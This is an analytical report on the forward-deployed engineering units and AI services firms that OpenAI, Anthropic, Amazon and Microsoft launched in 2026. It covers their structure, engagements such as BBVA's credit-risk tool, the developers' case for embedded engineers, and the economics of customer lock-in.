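# Forward-deployed engineers and AI services firms: why AI developers build them and what they mean for safety

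## What forward-deployed engineers do, and the firms that now employ them

A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation and builds a supplier's technology into that customer's systems and daily work. The role began at Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and large firms. In 2026 the developers of the leading AI models adopted it on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic each helped to found a services firm, which designs, builds and maintains AI systems for customers. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing and access to models, set up their own units. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* counts roughly $9 billion in commitments from the four companies between 4 May and 15 July 2026.

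The hiring had started earlier. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that postings for the role rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, presumably from a low base. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) puts the pay at more than $188,000.

A model does little for a bank or a hospital until somebody decides which records it may read, which software it may operate, which of its actions need a person's approval, and what gets logged. FDEs make or shape many of these configuration choices, so the new firms that employ them matter for safety as well as for business. An FDE who knows the model well may configure it well, but may also work for a company that earns more when the customer uses the model more. Observers disagree about how much each of these considerations matters, and about why developers wanted the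 work.

### The role and its neighbours

In *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Orosz (2025) defines a forward-deployed engineer (FDE) as a software engineer who alternates between the customer's teams and the supplier's product teams. Palantir called these engineers "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers. Anjor Kanekar, who spent seven years as an FDE there, told Orosz about working on the final assembly line at Airbus. Some colleagues worked at sites whose computers were not connected to outside networks, so the supplier could not fix problems remotely.

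FDEs still travel for work. Palantir expects its FDEs to spend about a quarter of their time with customers, according to Orosz. Colin Jarvis, OpenAI's head of forward-deployed engineering, says the guideline there is about half, and about 80% in Japan, in *Inside OpenAI’s Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026).

Three older jobs closely resemble the FDE's. A consultant studies a business and recommends changes that the client may not carry out, whereas an FDE writes the software and stays until people use it. Amazon drew this contrast when it launched its own FDE unit, adding that it structures the work around business results rather than billable hours. But Amazon competes with consultancies, and its contrast is too sharp because the large ones also build software.

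A sales engineer, or solutions engineer, shows a prospective customer that a product can do what the customer needs. This role overlaps considerably with that of a forward-deployed engineer (FDE). Orosz found that many start-ups send in an FDE to win over an undecided buyer, and the finance-software company Ramp includes helping to close deals in its job advert. The roles differ mostly in what happens after the customer signs, and in how much the engineer is expected to add to the supplier's core product.

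The systems integrator's programmer is the hardest to distinguish from an FDE. A systems integrator is a consulting or technology firm, such as Accenture or Capgemini, that fits other companies' software into a client's operations. Its programmer may work in the same place as an FDE and write much the same code. But the integrator did not make the product and has little power to change it, whereas an FDE can take faults to the people who build it.

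Jarvis gave Ojstersek the example of a customer in Japan that is moving old business applications to newer technology, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for one system. An FDE might spend one day with the payments team learning what the migration must preserve, the next writing tests based on those conversations, and another writing the migration code. When the FDE team noticed that a model kept making simple mistakes, it described precisely to OpenAI's researchers which tasks went wrong, such as "these conversions from COBOL to Java" (COBOL is a decades-old business programming language), and asked for more training examples like them.

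Some employers use the title more loosely. Lindy, which sells a platform for AI agents, expects its FDEs to act as the customer's technical consultant, and Orosz concluded that each company has its own version of the job. OpenAI does distinguish its FDEs from its solution architects, whose work is closer to ordinary professional services. The best single test of whether an "FDE" role is new is whether the work with customers feeds back into the company's product.

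### An engagement, step by step

OpenAI (2026) described a typical engagement when it launched its services firm, the OpenAI Deployment Company, on 11 May. The engineers start with a diagnostic to find where AI could create the most value in the customer's business. They then work with the customer's leadership and operating teams to pick a small number of workflows, which are repeated chains of tasks such as handling a billing complaint from first call to refund. Working inside the organisation, the FDEs design, build, test and deploy a system for each workflow. They connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, software tools, controls and business processes so that staff can rely on the system in daily work.

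Much of the difficulty lies in connecting the model to the customer's systems. OpenAI says its teams must design around security models, permissions, compliance requirements and old infrastructure from the start. To test the system, the engineers and the customer's experts collect real cases, agree on what a good answer looks like, and score the system against them. These tests are known as "evals". For the tractor maker John Deere, OpenAI's team reviewed hundreds of real examples with specialists before building the evaluation for a tool that advises farmers. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer* job advert makes the engineer responsible for everything from discovery to rollout, and measures success by production use, effect on the workflow, and test results that change product and model plans.

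The fullest account of real engagements is Jarvis's article *What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI*, which OpenAI's *AI Adoption* news page dates to 22 October 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 printed a full translation in *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？* ("What is it like to be an FDE at OpenAI?").

Jarvis wrote that in mid-2025 OpenAI sent about 15 FDEs to a large semiconductor company to work on verification. Verification means checking that a chip design behaves as intended, and it can take 70% of the effort in a chip project. Some of the engineers had started at OpenAI days earlier and had never worked on chips. The FDEs joined the customer's verification teams, studied chip design in their spare time, and built evals with the customer's engineers to check whether a model could write useful tests and diagnose failures correctly. They also built, for each of more than ten uses,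 a custom harness, which is the software that gives a model its task and lets it use tools.

All the uses went into production within three to six months, and early users adopted them. Jarvis reported a time saving of about 48% from using AI to generate targeted tests. Debugging time fell from weeks to hours.

The custom systems from the first phase worked, but each needed too much special integration to copy to another team. In the second phase, after OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had improved, one FDE tried rebuilding an application around it. (An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human direction.) The team then moved the other uses to Codex, and about 90% of the custom code in each project was no longer needed. In an example from August 2026, the first deployment took two months and extending it to a second team took one day.

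Sometimes the model itself falls short. Jarvis described a large telecoms company that wanted to extend an AI customer-service platform from text to voice, which made up about 90% of its service volume. When the engineers scoped the project, they found that OpenAI's model scored about 60% on the tests that mattered most for production, and they told the customer. They then brought in OpenAI's researchers, who supplied new versions of the model while the FDEs built the platform and set the standard each version had to meet. Over six months the score rose to 80% and then above 90%. An outside integrator could have built the same platform but could not have had the model improved.

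Tax AI, a system for accountants developed with the firm Thrive Holdings, processed 7,000 tax returns in a pilot and raised throughput by about 50%. Adapting the system to the rental property form alone took six weeks of engineering and review by practitioners. The target was 90% precision (the share of the system's entries that are right) and 90% recall (the share of the required entries that it finds).

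These figures come from the supplier. Jarvis's article describes no failed engagements and ends with an invitation to customers and job applicants. Accounts from customers are rarer. 赵, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, relays a Wall Street Journal report in which the Spanish bank BBVA described its experience. The bank's staff had worked for months on a tool for analysing credit risk. One OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some agents review the output of others, and accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has a stake too. If accuracy means the share of correct answers, the improved tool still gets one in five wrong, so the bank's analysts still have a lot to check.

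The semiconductor team was unusually large. Jarvis told the Journal that one to five FDEs normally join a customer, for months to years. He said the team aims to become unnecessary, because if the customer needs an FDE again for the same problem, the team did not really solve it. Amazon also designs its engagements so that the customer's engineers can take over.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes work that starts in a similar way, with a small team finding out where Anthropic's model, Claude, could help most. Its example is a group of medical practices whose clinicians lose hours a day to documentation, coding and insurers' authorisations. The engineers sit down with the clinicians and IT staff and build tools that fit the way they already work. Here, though, the firm is meant to support customers over the long term.

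### The organisations of 2026

OpenAI now has two groups of these engineers. The in-house team began in 2025 with two people and had grown to about 140 by August 2026, when Jarvis spoke to Ojstersek. Jarvis wants to keep it fairly small and have it bring what it learns from customers back to product and research. Growth is meant to happen at the Deployment Company, which then had about 200 people.

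OpenAI owns a majority of the Deployment Company and controls it, but runs it as a standalone business unit. Its partners are nineteen investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, led by the investment firm TPG with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. The initial investment exceeds $4 billion. Chatly's *OpenAI Launches OpenAI Deployment Company That Brings $4 Billion Push* cites Axios as reporting that the investors have a guaranteed minimum return. OpenAI intends to spend part of the money on buying other firms, and started with Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Stratechery's *The Deployment Company, Back to the 70s, Apple and Intel* notes that Tomoro was formed in alliance with OpenAI in 2023.

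Northslope was the next acquisition. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, interprets the purchase as a bet that helping businesses use AI matters more than having better models. Northslope's founders came from Palantir, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), so OpenAI was in a sense buying the method from people who had learned it where it originated. Axios wrote in July that the deal would bring the number of engineers to "hundreds", which only loosely matches Jarvis's later figure. The count probably depends on which staff are included and whether the acquisitions had closed.

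Anthropic chose a looser structure. On 4 May it announced a services firm with the investment companies Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and on 15 July the firm took the name Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describe it as a standalone company. It is built around Fractional AI, a services firm it bought in May. Fractional AI's two founders now run Ode as chief executive and chief technology officer, and engineers from Anthropic work with the firm. In *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, Parekh (2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures of about 160 senior engineers and $1.5 billion, of which Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each committed around $300 million. By those figures, Anthropic committed about a fifth of the money, though its share of the votes may differ.

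Ode is for mid-sized companies. Anthropic named community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, which could benefit from AI systems but lack the staff to build and run them.

Ode's founders describe it as a firm that puts Claude to work, but they have not announced a rule against using competitors' models. Its first acquisition suggests a close tie to Claude in practice. Fractional AI had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months, and that partnership was to end when it joined Ode, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). This evidence supports calling Ode "Claude first", but whether it is "Claude only" depends on contracts that the founders have not published.

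Amazon's $1 billion unit is part of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It is aimed at organisations that have finished experimenting with AI, particularly in regulated industries, financial services and government. Early customers include Southwest Airlines and the National Football League. Many of the unit's engineers also build AWS's own AI services. The unit uses AI agents in every phase of a project, with people guiding and verifying the work, and Amazon expects this to cut deployment from months to days. The finished systems run in the customer's own AWS account, which ties the customer more to Amazon's cloud than to a particular model.

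Microsoft announced its Frontier Company on 2 July, two days after Amazon's announcement, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 people. Microsoft called it the largest engineering organisation of its kind and said it went beyond forward-deployed engineering by adding industry knowledge and help with managing change. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’*, points out that it is not a separate company. Her sources described it as a makeover of Microsoft's existing consulting and cloud-architecture groups. She counts salespeople among the 6,000 and could not establish whether the $2.5 billion was new money. Tolomia (2026), in *Microsoft is deploying 6,000 engineers for customers to accelerate AI adoption*, also found that most of the staff already worked at Microsoft.

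Microsoft, however, offers the most freedom of the four in choosing a model. Its commercial chief, Judson Althoff, explained in the announcement that customers can pick models from OpenAI, Anthropic or open-source projects for each use (Estrada and Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's next big bet isn't on a model*). They do so on Microsoft's platform.

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic | AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | Microsoft Frontier Company |
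|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | OpenAI (majority and control), with outside investors | Standalone; backed by Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and other investors | Amazon; a unit of AWS | Microsoft; an internal unit |
| **Capital** | More than $4 billion | About $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion, perhaps partly existing budget |
| **Staff** | About 200 (August 2026) | About 160 engineers | No figure announced | 6,000, mostly existing employees |
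| **Target customers** | Organisations with complex operations; long-standing OpenAI customers first | Mid-sized companies | Organisations past the trial stage, especially regulated industries and government | Large enterprises worldwide |
| **Exclusivity** | Built around OpenAI's models | Built around Claude; no published ban on other models | Runs in the customer's AWS account | Choice of models, on Microsoft's platform |

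The capital row adds up to Forrester's $9 billion. About $5.5 billion of that belongs to the two ventures with outside investors, who expect a return from services. The other $3.5 billion is internal budget at companies that can recover the cost by billing customers for cloud services. Google may join this second group. In May, Stratechery relayed a report that Google Cloud planned to hire hundreds of FDEs.

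### Partners, investors and rivals

OpenAI counts more than one million businesses as customers, too many for two hundred engineers to serve. Consultancies and systems integrators still do the work for most of these businesses, and all four suppliers use such partners alongside their own engineers.

Anthropic's programme is the Claude Partner Network, whose members include Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Anthropic divides the market by size, with the integrators leading the work at the world's largest companies and Ode, which is also due to join the network, serving mid-sized ones. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, described demand as well beyond what any single delivery model could meet. If he is right, this division may not last long.

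OpenAI has its Frontier Alliance partners, and in July it put $150 million into a new network in which Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture help sell and install its products, according to 赵. OpenAI also uses the name Frontier for a platform on which companies run agents, and for the Enterprise Frontier Program, in which engineers from its Deployment Company work with the customer's own team to design and run those agents. Microsoft's Frontier Company is unrelated and works with Accenture, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC. Amazon promises its partners training and tools, and looks to them for industry knowledge and extra engineers.

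Several of these firms are involved in more than one of these arrangements. Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey hold stakes in the Deployment Company. Bain also belongs to OpenAI's partner network, and Capgemini works with Microsoft. Goldman Sachs, a bank with no consulting practice to protect, invested in both the Deployment Company and Ode.

A consultancy that partners with an AI developer gets training and early knowledge of the models its clients are asking about, and if it also invests in the developer's own services firm, it earns something if work moves there. The work could well move, because consultancies already sell the same work, which is finding where AI would pay, choosing the workflows and redesigning them. Axios described the AI companies as starting to do work traditionally left to consulting firms. Deloitte had already named its own forward-deployed engineering practice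 in December 2025, five months before the first of the developers' ventures, although Forrester saw it as a rebranding at the time.

The developers have their own reasons to work with competitors, which can supply both customers and staff. OpenAI says the Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses between them, and that its consultancies and integrators work with many thousands more. Each is a possible customer to which a partner can introduce the company. Anthropic says the firms in its network have millions of practitioners, compared with Ode's 160 engineers.

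Smaller partners are more exposed because they hold no shares in the new firms and lack the client lists that make Accenture a valuable partner. Foley expects that Microsoft's unit could cut some of them out by dealing with their customers directly. Channel Insider's *OpenAI DeployCo Expands Enterprise AI Services Push* is more hopeful, arguing that too few teams know how to get an AI system into lasting use. But it also says the balance between partners and AI developers shifts once the company that makes the model helps design the system around it.

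## The view that customers need the developer's own engineers

Consultancies were already installing AI systems when the developers entered the business, so the developers had to explain why a customer should want engineers who work for, or closely with, the company that makes the model. They argue, roughly, that models can already do much more than most organisations use them for. Closing that gap, they say, takes engineering that differs from one business to the next, and many companies have nobody who can do it. They claim that engineers close to the developer do it better because they know where the models fail and what the next ones will do, and that what these engineers learn on site improves the product for other customers.

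Companies make this argument in parts, across announcements, interviews and job adverts, and not every company makes every part. Unused capability and a shortage of skilled people are reasons to hire engineers from anywhere, so the case for hiring the developer's own engineers depends on the claims about closeness and learning. Developers sometimes add that embedded engineers make AI use safer, but the commercial case does not depend on that claim.

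### Unused capability

OpenAI calls the gap between what models can do and how people use them "capability overhang". Writing as the company's chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026) used the term in April in *The next phase of enterprise AI* and promised to close the gap by building AI into the way people work. 赵 reports that Arnaud Fournier, chief technology officer of the Deployment Company, told The Wall Street Journal that the gap had never been wider. On Anthropic's side, Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, says in Hellman & Friedman's launch announcement that companies everywhere see AI's potential but struggle to realize it.

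In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI tried to measure the gap between what its models can do and how people use them by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem. Among people on the same $20-a-month plan, someone at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. In an article quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, cited the sevenfold difference and described a mismatch between powerful models and shallow use by people and companies.

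The measure only weakly supports that conclusion. It compares keen users with ordinary ones, but the claim is about the gap between ordinary use and what the models could do. OpenAI's researchers themselves call the measure an imperfect proxy. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as a sign of higher productivity and would be the main beneficiary of heavier use. Some people also use more reasoning because they have harder questions.

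The same researchers have better evidence from companies. Among paying ChatGPT Enterprise users who were active each month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Firms therefore have capabilities they don't use, but a short training course would fix much of this without embedded engineers. The case for FDEs depends on capabilities that go unused because nobody has yet connected the systems to the company's records and processes. Whether that deeper use pays for itself is a separate question.

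### Work that differs from one business to the next

Anthropic says that putting Claude into a company's core operations takes hands-on engineering and close familiarity with how that company runs. OpenAI says its teams build custom systems instead of starting from a general product. Microsoft puts most weight on the customer's own data, expertise, workflows and ways of making decisions, and argues that engineers need to know the industry as well as the technology.

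Amazon describes this work most concretely. Its FDEs install software in the customer's cloud account that connects to the company's data sources and adds descriptions of what the data mean. The software then uses AI to build a knowledge graph, a map of the things the company deals with and how they relate, which agents consult as they work.

The developers' case is probably most secure where a model needs to know how a particular customer works. Suppose an airline records delays in three systems, each with its own definition of a delay. A model cannot work out from its training which definition the operations manager relies on. Somebody has to ask, settle on one definition and record it where an agent can find it. A more capable model might notice the conflict sooner, but it would still need the answer.

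It is less clear how much of the work will remain engineering. At the semiconductor company, a better coding agent made most of the custom code unnecessary, but the customer's own expertise in verifying chips presumably kept its value. If other projects go the same way, the business-specific part of the work will increasingly be knowledge that the customer's staff already have, and customers may need outside engineers for less time.

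### A shortage of people who can do it

Anthropic (2026) said in the press release launching its services venture that the expertise needed to build and maintain these systems is scarce even in the world's most sophisticated organisations. Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, called the supply of skilled implementation partners one of the most significant bottlenecks to adoption. MarketScale, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says Blackstone had noticed the problem while working with consultancies and small AI firms across the companies it owns. Amazon says many of its customers asked for expert engineers to work directly with their teams.

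Pay is part of the problem for a mid-sized company. OpenAI offers $230,000 to $385,000 a year, plus equity, to an engineer in San Francisco who supports its FDEs. A regional health system would struggle to match that, and might not have enough work to keep one busy after the first few AI systems. A services firm can share one engineer among several customers, which helps with both problems. Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs similarly said the venture would widen access to FDEs for mid-sized firms.

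The investors have seen the shortage first-hand, because the companies they own are among the venture's first intended customers. They also stand to gain from both the services firm and any increase in their other companies' profits. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* describes private equity firms and AI developers as still working out how to hire enough engineers. Unless the ventures train people or get more done with each engineer, they will mostly take staff from other employers who need the same skills.

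### What closeness to the developer adds

In the press release, Anthropic argues that Claude's capabilities shift monthly or even weekly, so systems built on Claude have to change too, and engineers who work closely with Anthropic's researchers can design for that from the start. OpenAI goes further, saying that the Deployment Company's engineers can build for where its models are headed and that this lets customers get ahead of competitors.

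The benefit would be less wasted work. An engineer who knows that the next model will read scanned forms reliably will not spend six weeks writing software to correct misread ones. But insiders do not always foresee such improvements. OpenAI's own engineers built the custom code for the semiconductor company. They may still have been right to build it, since the customer had working systems within months.

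The developer's own engineers can also get the model changed, as OpenAI's researchers did for the telecoms company whose voice system fell short. That advantage is harder for an outsider to copy than knowledge of future releases, which OpenAI could share as fully with an outside integrator as with the Deployment Company. If it chooses not to, its engineers have an advantage that comes from access to information rather than skill.

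Amazon and Microsoft mean something different by closeness. Many of Amazon's FDEs also build its AI services, so they know most about the cloud software around the model. Microsoft argues that customers should not be locked into one model and lets them choose among several developers' products. Its engineers probably can't know all of those models as well as the developers' own engineers do. If Microsoft is right, being able to compare models matters more than knowing one developer's plans.

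Axios describes leading models as increasingly comparable and says FDEs are valuable because they speak both technical and business language. That skill would be just as useful in an engineer from Accenture.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

BBVA provides the most detailed evidence from a customer. The accuracy of a tool built by its risk team rose from below 60% to 80% after one OpenAI engineer suggested a new design. The engineer's main addition was a set of agents to audit the other agents' work. Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, told The Wall Street Journal that the team had been developing the tool on its own until the engineer got involved. Wallstreetcn's *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment! Following Microsoft, OpenAI Establishes "FDE Company"* (2026) retells the Journal's account, which was published on 31 July.

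A design like this helps when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. For example, one agent might take a company's total debt from its annual report, and a second might check the figure against the page it came from and send it back if it doesn't match. This works less well when both agents misread the page in the same way.

BBVA already had technical expertise, including its own development centres for analytics and AI. According to OpenAI, the bank's staff built more than 2,900 custom versions of ChatGPT in their first five months with ChatGPT Enterprise. One of them, Credit Analysis Pro, gathered information for credit analysts from annual reports and the press, though it may be unrelated to the tool in the Journal's account. BBVA's experience is therefore weak evidence about mid-sized firms that lack technical staff, but it shows that capable people with full access to a model can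 still get stuck on how to build with it, and that one experienced engineer can help them make progress again.

The bank project cannot show how much of the improvement came from the engineer. No second team at the bank carried on alone or worked with an independent consultant for comparison. The bank's staff might have found the same design on their own a few months later. A newer model might have arrived during the project and raised the score by itself, which is a real possibility if models change as fast as Anthropic says. The two accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without knowing whether the team used the same test cases before and after.

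BBVA was also not a random example, because it had a strategic partnership with OpenAI from the end of 2025, holds a stake in the Deployment Company, and plans to bring the same services to its own corporate clients. The change López described was one of design and required no unreleased model or private knowledge of OpenAI's plans, so a good engineer from another firm might have suggested it.

The rise to 80% is still valuable. If accuracy means the share of outputs that are right, it more than halved the errors. But the analysts do not know which outputs are wrong, so they have to check all of them unless the tool can reliably flag the doubtful ones.

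The time the tool saves depends on its accuracy, *a*, and the time needed to check one output, *c*, measured as a fraction of the time needed to do the analysis by hand. If the analysts check every output and redo each wrong one by hand, the average time per case is *c* + (1 − *a*), compared with 1 without the tool. The tool therefore saves time only when *c* is smaller than *a*. If checking takes half as long as doing the analysis, the tool saves 10% of the time at 60% accuracy and 30% at 80%, so the engineer's redesign would have tripled the saving. If checking takes 80% as long, which is plausible when an analyst has to reread the source documents, the improved tool saves nothing.

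This assumes that the analysts catch every mistake. Catching them may get harder as the tool improves, because people who find fewer errors tend to look less carefully. Also, if the 80% refers to single entries rather than whole files, and a credit file contains five entries with independent errors, only about a third of the files will be free of mistakes.

### From fieldwork to product

Developers also send their own engineers to learn from customers. In its London job advert, OpenAI asks FDEs to turn working methods into tools, playbooks or building blocks for others, and to tell researchers where the models succeed and where they could improve. A second OpenAI advert, *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*, describes how a solution for one customer can become part of a product.

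The process starts with a "pod", a small group of FDEs assigned to one customer. A platform engineer joins the pod temporarily to help with design and code. When several customers have the same need, the platform engineer writes a proposal for a shared feature, with criteria for success and a plan for testing it within the limits of real projects. The engineer and the product team that will own the feature then agree on what to generalise, what to leave specific to each customer, and when the work is ready to hand over. The advert's example is a "Context Platform", which the engineer may lead from requirements to implementation.

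OpenAI calls this cycle "build, prove, generalize" and says it contributed to several products, including its toolkit for programming agents and its tools for testing models. Dresser also says OpenAI's Frontier platform was built on lessons from direct work with hundreds of large companies. Findings can also go to the researchers who train the models. Jarvis told Ojstersek that when FDEs report a weakness, they describe the kind of task that went wrong instead of the customer's exact problem.

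That habit matters because customers may not want their supplier to learn too much. A rival bank could adopt the idea of agents that check other agents without harming BBVA, but BBVA would not want a rival to get its rules for judging borrowers. Microsoft uses this worry as a selling point, promising not to train models on customers' data or intellectual property in ways that erode what sets those customers apart. Amazon says each customer project "compounds intelligence for their next", which seems to mean that the customer keeps what is learned. OpenAI's engineers have to decide case by case what is general enough to share.

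The learning argument explains OpenAI's small in-house team better than it explains the Deployment Company, whose main goal is to solve customers' problems. OpenAI also expects the Deployment Company to spot patterns and spread them, but if learning were the main purpose, a small team with well-chosen customers would probably be enough, without $4 billion of investment.

### Could independent integrators do the same work?

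The main objection to the developers' case is that independent firms already do this work. The team at the core of Ode was an independent firm and an OpenAI partner until Anthropic's venture bought it. Its engineers were competent before the purchase, and they had built their skills on a competitor's models.

BBVA once praised IBM, an outside supplier, in much the same terms. IBM quotes the bank's global head of data, Ricardo Martín Manjón, who said the partnership stood out because the bank worked with people who know models really well. This counts against the idea that only OpenAI's staff could have helped the bank, though it does not prove that any integrator could have, because the quotation is an endorsement on IBM's own website and IBM develops its own models.

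The suppliers' conduct also supports the objection. Anthropic leaves the work at the largest companies to systems integrators. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that IBM is bringing OpenAI-trained FDEs into its consulting services. Amazon announced a program in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* (Pinapala) to build teams with Amazon credentials inside consulting firms and give them reusable software for delivering projects.

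Integrators may be better at some parts of the job. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Journal that the AI developers lack direct access to boards and senior executives and cannot give them in-depth advice on how to change a business. OpenAI responded that it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

The developers can reply that they are adding to a short supply, as Gray argued, and that somebody has to work out the methods before anyone can teach them to IBM. Training also goes out of date quickly when models change every month, which favours people who talk to the researchers regularly. An integrator that finds a fault in the model can report it but cannot assign researchers to fix it.

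These are good reasons for a developer to keep some engineers in the field and stay in close contact with its partners, but weaker reasons to own a large services firm. The developer's own people are hardest to replace when a project needs a better model to succeed, as at the telecoms company. A customer that can use a released model unchanged might do just as well with a trained integrator.

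## The view that services firms exist to win revenue and keep customers

If the developers only wanted businesses to adopt AI faster, training more consultants at firms such as Accenture would probably have been cheaper than building new companies. *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, makes the fullest case that they wanted to become part of customers' operations before competing models become interchangeable. Activant accepts that companies struggle to put AI to use, but doubts that this explains why OpenAI promised its investors a high return, or why both developers' ventures bought services firms when they could have relied on partners.

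A commercial motive is compatible with useful work. The engineer who improved BBVA's credit-risk tool may have both helped the bank and made it more dependent on OpenAI. If Activant is right, we would expect developers to be willing to underprice their engineers, and customers to find it expensive to change models later.

### Engineers as a way to sell model use

An ordinary services firm has to charge more for its engineers than they cost. An AI developer can charge less, because the systems its engineers build keep using its models after the engineers leave. Activant gives the example of an engineer who costs $400,000 a year and brings in a hypothetical $5 million a year of model use. It assumes a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the model) of 50% to 70%, so the developer would earn at least $2.5 million a year from the engineer's work and could afford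 to charge nothing for it.

That result depends almost entirely on the $5 million, which is an assumption. Smaller illustrative numbers give a less favorable result. Suppose a developer sends five engineers to a customer for six months, at a full cost of $350,000 each per year. The project costs $875,000. If the finished system adds $100,000 a month in model use at a 50% gross margin, the developer earns $50,000 a month and needs 17.5 months to recover its costs. If the customer also pays a $500,000 fee, the developer has $375,000 left to recover, which takes 7.5 months.

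Early cancellation changes the result a lot:

| Customer cancels after | Developer's gain or loss, no fee | With a $500,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months of use | −$575,000 | −$75,000 |
| 12 months | −$275,000 | +$225,000 |
| 24 months | +$325,000 | +$825,000 |
| 36 months | +$925,000 | +$1,425,000 |

In general, the developer's profit is *F* + *muT* − *C*, where *F* is the fee, *m* the gross margin, *u* the extra monthly use, *T* the number of months the customer stays and *C* the cost of the engineers. If customers have the same chance of cancelling every month, the developer breaks even on average when that chance is *mu*/(*C* − *F*). Without a fee, this is 5.7% a month, so a developer could lose nearly half its customers each year and still expect a profit.

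The calculation is too favourable to the developer in two ways. It should count only use that the customer would not have bought anyway, which is hard to know. It also assumes steady prices. If the price of model use halved after a year and the margin stayed at 50%, the payback time without a fee would rise from 17.5 months to 23. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that OpenAI's recent growth came partly from aggressive price cuts.

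Ode does not fit the idea of free engineers very well. The Information reported that Ode is pushing customers to pay for results, so it seems to want the services themselves to make money. Its ownership gives it a reason to. Anthropic put in about a fifth of the capital. The other investors get a share of Ode's profits but would gain from higher sales of Claude only if they also owned shares in Anthropic, so they would have grounds to object if Ode worked at break-even to increase Claude's use.

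Palantir is the precedent for accepting early losses. In its 2020 prospectus, the document a company publishes before its shares start trading, Palantir reported a net loss of about $580 million on revenue of about $743 million for 2019, sixteen years after its founding. It sorted its customers into three phases. In the "Acquire" phase it ran pilots at little or no charge, and in the "Expand" phase it still spent more on a customer than it earned. Customers in the "Scale" phase had a contribution margin of 55%, the share of revenue left after the costs of selling to and serving them. Palantir only put a customer in the Scale phase if the margin was positive, which inflates that figure. The company made its first annual profit in 2023.

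Activant calls the comparison with Palantir half right. Palantir's engineers turned custom work into features of a platform that only Palantir sold, so customers who wanted the platform had to stay. AI developers already have their products, and several competitors sell similar ones, so their early losses will pay off only if customers have some other reason to stay.

### Why customers might find it hard to leave

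Oliver Williamson studied this problem in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He examined investments that are worth much more with one partner than with any other, such as a factory built next to its only customer. A buyer can choose among many suppliers before signing a contract. Once both sides have made such investments, each would lose by leaving, so open competition gives way to bargaining between the two. Williamson called this shift the "fundamental transformation".

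Even a detailed contract leaves gaps, because nobody can list everything that might happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, builds its theory on this fact. In their model, whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in every case the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore affects how the two sides split the gains when they bargain again, and a party that expects to do badly will invest less beforehand.

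Suppose a hospital group spends $2 million of its staff's time teaching an AI system its billing rules. The result is worth $3 million with the current supplier but only $1 million with another, because most of the work would need redoing. When the contract comes up for renewal, renewing is therefore worth $2 million more than switching. If the two sides split that equally, the supplier takes $1 million through higher prices. The hospital group keeps $2 million, the same amount it spent, so it gains nothing from a project that created $1 million of net value.

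Now suppose the hospital group owns the test cases, instructions and connecting code in a form another supplier can use, and the work would be worth $2.5 million with that supplier. By the same reasoning, the group keeps $2.75 million and comes out $750,000 ahead. So ownership of these materials matters even to a customer that never expects to change suppliers.

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) surveys research on switching costs, which are what a customer would lose or pay by moving to another supplier. If moving would cost $1 million, the current supplier can charge up to about $1 million more than an equally good competitor before the customer leaves. Suppliers know this in advance, so they compete for new customers with low opening prices, sometimes below cost. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". The low opening price may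 make up for much of the later overcharge.

Providing engineers cheaply or for free would fit this pattern, but a new firm might also charge little because it has to prove itself. Better evidence would be a developer charging more at renewal to customers with custom systems than to customers who could easily leave. The developers' ventures only started in mid-2026, so there have probably been few renewals.

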